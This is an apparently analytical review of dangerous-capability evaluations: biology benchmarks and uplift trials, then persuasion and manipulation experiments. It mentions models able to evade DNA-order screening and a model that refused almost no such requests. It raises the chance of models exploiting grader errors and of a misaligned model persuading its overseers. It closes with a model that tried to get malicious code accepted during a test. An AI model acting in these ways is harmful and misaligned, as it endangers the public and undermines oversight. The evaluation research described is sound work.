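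The leak made the test much easier. A model that judges each of five proteins at random has a one in 32 chance of getting all of them right. If it knows that exactly one binds, it can pick one at random and have a one in five chance, not far below the old 30% threshold. Astra scored 0%, so the leak cannot have inflated its result, but a later model's improvement might have had nothing to do with biology. Someone found the flaw by reading what the models wrote, and could not have found it from the scores alone.

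In the other test, models had to design DNA sequences that bind to the proteins that control genes. Another AI model graded the designs by predicting how well they would bind, and OpenAI compared the designs with those from a free design tool. Astra beat the tool 11% of the time; the threshold was 90%. OpenAI objected that nobody had checked the predictions in a laboratory. A strong model might learn to exploit the grader's mistakes and raise its score without improving its designs.

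### SecureBio's results

SecureBio tests OpenAI's models before release, with their biology filters switched off. Besides VCT, it has a test of standard molecular biology methods and one on human pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. Its most advanced test, World-Class Biology, has 96 questions on topics that only a handful of specialists know. Models write free-form answers, and graders check for points that each answer must or must not contain.

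According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on VCT when SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced the test in 2025, and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. GPT-5.5 scored 52% in April 2026 and beat all the virologists. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* ranked that model above every human expert on all four knowledge tests. The comparisons are a little uneven because many experts answered only some of the questions. One person beat GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology but had answered only two questions.

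Progress since then has been uneven. With GPT-6 Astra, the VCT score rose to 57.8%, but the World-Class Biology score fell to 61.6%, from 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, reports that the newest model scored about 61% on VCT and improved slightly on human pathogens, but scored lower on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

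It also ran a revised version of VCT that is harder to solve with test-taking shortcuts. Models that had been relying on shortcuts should have scored lower on it. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7%, almost exactly the same as on the old version, and GPT-6.2 Astra also did about equally well on both. This is good evidence that the high scores reflect knowledge of virology.

SecureBio also gives models longer computational tasks. In one, the model has to rebuild biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. The helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra recovered 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's results ranged from 78% to 107%, so in some cases it outperformed the original tool.

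Another task tests whether models can get past the safety screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. GPT-6 Astra produced the first response to earn full marks, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the approach would be efficient or reliable in practice. In the same test, with the filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2% of the requests, whereas previous models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

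The group's scientists also question the models directly. Three of them spent about 22 hours with two early versions of GPT-5.5. When given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study that had not yet been published. The scientists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but that it still needed a person involved because its judgement was limited.

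### New tests for GPT-6.2

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both High in biology and chemistry (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests that decide the High and Critical levels and tests that are only informational. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes several exploratory tests.

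Bio-Probe tests the model's estimates of how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. EUREKA-Bench tests whether the model can invent new methods for computational biology, with accuracy and originality graded separately. In a third exercise, by Sequitur Research, the model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms and has to recover from its own mistakes. The simulated facility is advanced and well equipped, so success there would be weak evidence of what someone could do in a makeshift lab. OpenAI has not yet set an indicative threshold for this exercise.

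OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a helpful-only version would suggest dangerous new ideas. They found it weak at this, because it struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. The finding is reassuring about users who lack specialist knowledge and are looking for an idea, whom the experts imitated with short, open-ended prompts. But the Critical threshold also covers a skilled scientist who already has an idea and works on it with the model for weeks, which this exercise didn't test.

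### From test scores to real-world risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a long review by a data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence, is mainly about how far all these measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner introduces it as a guide to how the benchmarks connect to real-world risk and what work remains.

Written troubleshooting questions differ from laboratory work partly because the question writer has already noticed that something went wrong and chosen the details that matter. A beginner might do neither, and could leave the crucial fact out of the description they give the model. Ho and Berg also point to "somatic" tacit knowledge, the manual skill that people acquire by doing the work, which a multiple-choice test cannot measure. Written tests also provide little evidence about whether someone could obtain a well-equipped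 laboratory without attracting attention.

Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of these gaps. Virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as clearly more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. People can also put much of their tacit knowledge into words when asked the right question. A model that outscores every virologist on such questions can probably help a beginner, although the score doesn't show how much.

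Written tests were most useful when models failed them, because, as Ho and Berg argue, a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk. VCT can no longer be used to reassure people about leading models, since OpenAI's current threshold is 31% and o3 had already scored 43.8% in 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 61% leaves plenty of room for improvement, so VCT can still be used to rank models, but further gains will not change which side of the threshold they are on.

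Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied saturation question by question. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about models, but a set of difficult ones still does. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk, which suggests that newer models have improved at more than easy exams.

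Harder questions would make it easier to tell models apart, but they wouldn't necessarily make the tests more relevant. A novice trying to produce a known agent may not need facts that only a handful of specialists know. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that it remains unclear whether high scores translate into help for beginners. Finding out requires giving the models to beginners and observing what they manage to do.

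## Trials of how much AI helps people do dangerous biology

An uplift trial gives the same task to people with an AI model and people without one, then compares how well they do.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers look for participants who resemble the people in the threat model. They recruit students or others with almost no laboratory experience to study beginners, and biologists with PhDs to study well-resourced teams. The control group can use the internet but not AI, so researchers have to block both chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines.

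Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. If participants could choose, the more motivated or able ones might pick the model, and their group would do better even if the model didn't help. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, including ones nobody thought to measure, although a small trial can still end up with most of the able people in one group.

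The task has to be a harmless stand-in for making a weapon. In a planning trial, participants write a plan or a protocol and experts grade it. In a laboratory trial, they use similar skills on safe materials, and researchers can often use instruments to determine who succeeded. Graders should not know which group produced the work, in case their expectations affect the scores. Participants always know whether they have a model, which may affect their confidence and effort.

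Researchers should also register their main measure of success before they see any results. A trial can produce dozens of comparisons, and one of them will probably look striking by chance.

### Early planning trials

OpenAI published one of the first controlled trials in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and asked them about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet and half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

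In the same month, Mouton, Lucas and Guest published a study for RAND, a research organisation, in which 36 people, from novices to experts, planned biological attacks. Those who used one model scored slightly lower than those with only the internet, and those who used another scored slightly higher. Again, neither difference was significant. The participants used public versions of the models, and the models' refusals hindered them.

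Anthropic's trials a year later had more effect on policy. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers trials of how much the models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable, but criticise earlier trials of this kind for having as few as eight to ten participants. Based on these trials and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached a capability threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. A trial that small gives only a rough estimate of uplift, which is enough for a precautionary decision.

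### Novices in a real laboratory

None of these trials showed whether people could carry out their plans. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 novices at Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. METR (2026), where one of the trial's senior authors works, says the trial aimed to find out whether novices could use AI to do laboratory tasks they couldn't do without it.

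The participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before learning which group they were in. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

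The tasks modelled reverse genetics, which is making a virus from a known genetic sequence. After a first task of practising with pipettes, participants could attempt the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. The fifth task was to measure an RNA sample. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed those from different groups, so the staff who assessed them could not tell who had used a model.

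Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance as their main outcome, and it showed no sign of a benefit from the models. It also showed that a few novices can complete these tasks using only the internet.

### How a trial can miss a real effect

Hong and colleagues measured uplift as the success rate with models divided by the success rate without them:

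(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. To see how far chance could have moved the result, one common method takes the natural logarithm of the ratio, about −0.24, and calculates its standard error from the counts:

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −1.51 to 1.04 on the logarithmic scale, which converts to a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 2.83 for the ratio. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

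The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. If models doubled the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing), the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12.3%, and nine or ten of the 77 people would typically succeed instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of this size. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 315 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

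The trial's organisers thought it was large enough because they assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. Both sets of figures were much too high, mainly because assembling the DNA and producing the virus proved harder than expected.

Growing cells was easier, and the models seem to have helped with it. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that met the standard. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. These were secondary results, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust them for the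 number of comparisons they made, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

The group with models also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. They also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. With it, they estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Their estimate for the three core tasks together was a factor of 1.32, even though the group with models had done slightly worse on them, because the calculation also used results from the other tasks. Using those results is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree with each task, but the help seems to have varied a good deal. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells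 but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembly.

The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help in the laboratory. A very large average benefit looks unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects on computer-based tasks. They gave novices questions from eight collections, including the virology test VCT, and let them spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered the written questions, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, typically one each, either with models or without.

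Overall, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of success rates exaggerates the difference, and the exaggeration grows as success becomes more common. The effect is still large, and the interval is well above 1.

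On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the virologists' average of about 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, compared with 31.0% for experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On a molecular biology test, the experts still outscored the novices, 32.5% to 25.3%.

Models showed no benefit in one task, a long virology exercise in which novices without them scored 58.2% and novices with them scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the paper that the exercise was based on, and they think this removed much of the advantage a model would have given, because nobody had to search for the paper. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

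*From Protocol to Pipette (2026)* compares this study with the Active Site trial and calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to measure the risk. It describes both as randomised controlled trials, but the term fits the Active Site trial better, because Zhang and colleagues used a fixed alternating order for the ten people who did the written tasks. Most of those ten were paid staff, and some participants had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than an ordinary beginner would. These weaknesses alone probably don't explain such a large effect, but its exact size may not apply to other people.

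### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic's tests in 2026 mostly involved people who already knew biology. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. The method is already published, so the trial tested whether they could assemble and apply specialist knowledge. Graders used a 96-point scheme with 18 critical points, and failing any one of these would ruin the whole procedure.

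| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working without a biologist | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and even the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 critical failures as the threshold for notable ability. Small differences between groups of ten or twelve may not mean much, since the failure count was higher for Opus 4.6 than for the older Opus 4.5. The earlier group also had four days to use its 16 hours, while the later ones had three.

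In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophe involving a biological agent. There was no control group, so graders compared their plans with those from earlier models. The graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. In several cases, the model had elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

Anthropic changed the exercise for Claude Mythos 5 in June. Each of the five teams had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. All five teams chose the same general class of agent, which fits other evidence that the model was weak at generating original ideas.

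### What experts and generalists could do with the models

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it is. Anthropic asks them to rate the uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). It treats a median rating of 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time, as a warning about known weapons. For new weapons, the warning requires a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and at least three of them.

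More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview, and their median rating was 2. Two biologists gave it a 3, equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Anthropic again reports a median of 2 from the biologists in the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model the same or lower. No expert had yet given any of the models a 4.

The ratings depend heavily on who gives them. Two chemists considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helped most in areas they knew least about. One suggested that people may be worse at spotting errors outside their own field, which would make the model seem more useful there than it is. Red-teaming is good for finding how a model fails, but without a control group it cannot show how much better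 people do with the model.

Anthropic also set up a tabletop exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using AI models. With Mythos 5, two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools.

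Anthropic considered this its strongest evidence that a model might be able to substitute for scarce specialists. But there were only six teams, and generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance alone. Every team also used the model, so the exercise could not show how far apart specialists and generalists would have been without it.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a submission. The strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Together, the two exercises make it plausible that the model closes much of the gap between generalists and specialists in written work. Specialists still had some advantage because they noticed details the model had missed,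 such as a conflict between resistance genes that act on connected pathways.

### Why planning and laboratory results differ

A model can do most of a written task by itself. On the molecular biology test used by Zhang and colleagues, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%, so the novices would have done better by copying its answers. In cell culture, a person still has to handle the equipment, keep the work sterile and recognise when something looks wrong.

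Hong and colleagues found signs of this gap in how people used the models. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Those with access to models found them less useful by the eighth week than in the second. Forty per cent of them never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have been enough.

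Beginners may also be unable to tell good advice from bad. Anthropic saw a similar pattern among trained people, who tended to catch Mythos 5.1's errors if they knew how to challenge it and to carry them forward otherwise. This would help explain why models appear to speed up experienced researchers but help novices much less.

Some of the difference comes from how researchers measure success. A graded score rises with every improvement, but a laboratory procedure can fail because of a single mistake. In Anthropic's virology trial, critical failures fell from 6.6 to 4.3, but both protocols would still have failed in practice, so a pass-or-fail measure would have shown no uplift. If models continue to improve, results on a pass-or-fail measure could change suddenly once the last few errors are gone. Tracking intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, gives earlier warning.

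The main laboratory evidence comes from trials with novices, while Anthropic's planning trials in 2026 used biologists with PhDs. There is little or no public evidence on how much models help trained biologists in the lab. This gap is important because someone who already has the manual skills and can recognise a bad answer may need much less help to become dangerous.

### How long a result stays useful

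Participants in the Active Site trial started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and got access to GPT-5 two weeks before the end. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, these were no longer the leading models. Anthropic alone then announced Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another upgrade in November. A laboratory trial that takes eight weeks to run, and longer to plan and analyse, cannot keep up with such frequent releases.

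A finding of little uplift goes out of date quickly as models improve. People may also become better at using models, and companies may connect them to tools that automate laboratory work. A finding of large uplift should last longer, since later models are unlikely to be much less helpful unless their safeguards improve. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

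Search engines now include AI summaries, so a control group without any AI is becoming less typical of how people use the internet. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, which captures the combined help from several generations of models. Comparing each model only with its predecessor could make a large total increase look like a series of small ones.

### What the stand-in tasks leave out

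Hong and colleagues gave their participants an easier job in some ways than an attacker would have. They supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and let people attempt most of them separately, so nobody had to carry a single virus through the whole process. Success in the trial doesn't show that someone could set up a laboratory unnoticed, and the trial didn't cover turning a virus into a weapon.

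The work was also harder because participants could not ask anyone for help or study the tasks outside the sessions, and had to stop after eight weeks. A real group might work for a year, recruit someone with laboratory experience and be far more determined than students paid by the hour. Average results are also a poor guide to what the rare, unusually capable person could do, and such people may account for much of the risk.

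Forecasters expect the risk of harm to increase by less than the uplift measured in the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

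## Experiments on persuasion and mass influence

In a persuasion experiment, researchers measure how far a model changes what participants think or do. The participants stand in for an attacker's targets rather than for attackers, as in an uplift trial.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Participants usually rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to talk with a persuader or to join a control group, whose members might chat with a model about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If the final ratings average 58 in the persuasion group and 50 in the control group, the persuasive effect is eight points. Without a control group, researchers could mistake changes that would have happened anyway for persuasion.

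Opinions people report minutes after a conversation may not last, so some researchers ask again weeks or months later. Others measure behaviour, for example by giving participants a little money and inviting them to donate it.

Early tests were cruder. In OpenAI's "MakeMeSay" game, a model tried to get an unsuspecting partner to say a chosen word, which takes conversational skill but doesn't require changing anyone's mind. Automated tests don't measure whether anyone changed their mind either. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, explains that automated tests can detect persuasive arguments in a model's answers. But how well an argument works depends on the reader and their existing views, so the institute relies on randomised trials.

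### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest contest between models and skilled people, which consisted of four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments concerned ten UK policy questions. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were typing to a person or a model.

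The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points (95% interval) | AI's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
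| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

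In the fourth experiment, a model and 18 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. The model increased donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The model's estimated effect was more than three times as large, but the canvassers' figure is so imprecise that the true ratio could be quite different. The difference of 14.7 pence between the model and the canvassers (11.3 to 18.1) is more certain.

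These results are strong evidence about text conversations between strangers. The canvassers might have done better in person, and neither side had the trust that a friend or family doctor has. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a much smaller decision than changing a vote or handing over savings.

### What makes a model persuasive

The models' main advantage seems to be how much information they can deliver. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Because the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, their effects can't be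 separated from this experiment alone, but the number of claims also predicted which groups of human persuaders did best.

*Just the Facts* (2026) tested the same explanation with models that argued against conspiracy theories. The effect dropped sharply when researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. But asking it to be brief, which cut the number of claims by about a third, made no clear difference. The two findings are consistent if each extra claim adds less persuasion than the one before. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, cutting a third of them would reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points, which an experiment of that size would probably not detect.

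Other suspected causes matter less. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, compared 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Further training aimed at persuasion had a larger effect than model size, and tailoring arguments to the individual had little effect.

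Researchers disagree about whether conversation persuades people more than a single message does. In the *Levers* study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, a gain of about three points. Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no evidence that either interaction or personal targeting worked much better than one generic message. The *Levers* result deserves more weight here because detecting a three-point difference takes a very large sample, which that study had.

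Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories, but they were much worse at promoting them when told to give only accurate information. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try.

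Changes in opinion also do not reliably predict changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised petition signing by nearly 20 percentage points, but the approaches that changed opinions most were not the most effective at changing behaviour. A developer that measures only opinions could therefore underestimate a model's ability to get people to act.

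### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind's tests concern manipulation rather than persuasion with good evidence, which is usually harmless. The company defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes the experiments behind the results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the document the company published about that model.

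The company ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques, and others talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive. The control group read one-sided information cards. At the end, participants could agree to an action in principle and then commit money to it.

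Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed participants' beliefs and behaviour. The results varied by topic and country, so a reassuring result on health advice in Britain may not hold for investment advice in India. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Counting suspicious phrases in transcripts is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people, but it may not show how effectively a model manipulates them.

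The tests have two weaknesses as a measure of danger. Participants may have changed their minds because of legitimate arguments, so Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulation. The control group also read one-sided material, so the comparison measures only how much more a conversation persuades people than that material does, which is probably less than the conversation's total effect.

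### Why eight weeks of covert argument did so little

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday chatbot use than the experiments above, which all exposed people directly to a persuader. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

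Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert effect may be zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about √(1/1,050 + 1/1,050), or 0.044 standard deviations, before adjusting for earlier opinions. That gives a rough 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.12 for the covert effect. The top of this range is a third of the estimate for the open conversation.

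The 21 points can't be compared directly with the smaller figures from the contest with debaters, because the units are different. The 21 points are based on people changing sides on a yes-or-no question, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured average movement along a scale. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would be about 11 points. That is close to the 13 or 14 points that AI achieved against the control group in their experiments, so the two studies broadly agree on open persuasion.

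The covert chatbot probably failed because it had few chances to argue. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues spent a median of 14 minutes on one policy and received dozens of claims about it. People who use a chatbot for recipes and work emails may rarely mention a particular economic policy, and when they do, they want an answer to their own question. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models shifted opinions when told to argue a side, but not when they only gave information.

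In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. This suggests that a campaign could be open about its aims and still persuade people, provided they agreed to talk to the AI.

### From one conversation to a whole society

The effect of persuasive conversations on a vote depends heavily on how many voters have them. Suppose that in a referendum with ten million voters, a conversation raises support for a policy by 21 percentage points among the people who have one, and 40% of that effect remains a month later, in line with the 36% to 42% in the *Levers* study. If 1% of voters have the conversation, about 8,000 will still have changed sides after a month, or 0.08% of the electorate. If 30% have it, about 250,000 will, or 2.5%, which could decide a close vote.

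Researchers pay participants to talk to chatbots, but a campaign would find it extremely difficult to get 30% of a country to spend 15 minutes arguing with one. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, accounted for this by separating whether people receive a message from whether they accept it. Simon cites their estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful, but it wouldn't transform politics.

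The effect also has to last long enough to matter. Five to ten months after their experiments on policy, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. This fading protects elections less than long-term public opinion, because a campaign can hold its conversations in the final week before the vote.

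Opponents can respond to AI persuasion. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* describes an experiment before the 2024 US election in which a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump. If both campaigns used such chatbots on a similar scale, much of the effect would cancel out. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of conspiracy promotion, though a correction helps only the people it reaches.

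### Whether persuasion is an extreme risk

Sceptics can point to each of these obstacles, and to the lack of visible damage. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible in the real world, and finds no evidence that they are. This is strong evidence against very large effects but weaker evidence against small ones, since a shift of one or two points is hard to detect in an election that many other things influence. Even a successful campaign would be several steps away from mass death or economic collapse, because changed opinions would first have to lead to something like a war.

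The obstacles are much smaller for a company that already has people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind them could choose which positions their models will argue for. Such a company would not need to pay for people's attention, and rivals might not notice the persuasion in time to counter it. If the one-point covert effect is real and applies to most users, it could change the result of a close election. So far, there is little sign that companies are trying to influence votes this way. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports on an audit before the 2026 midterms in which ChatGPT endorsed a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

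Some dangerous kinds of persuasion don't need a mass audience. A misaligned model might only have to convince the few people who oversee it, and a criminal might only have to convince one employee with the right password. Rival campaigns and people's limited attention offer little protection against such targeted persuasion. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, during a cyber security test, tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

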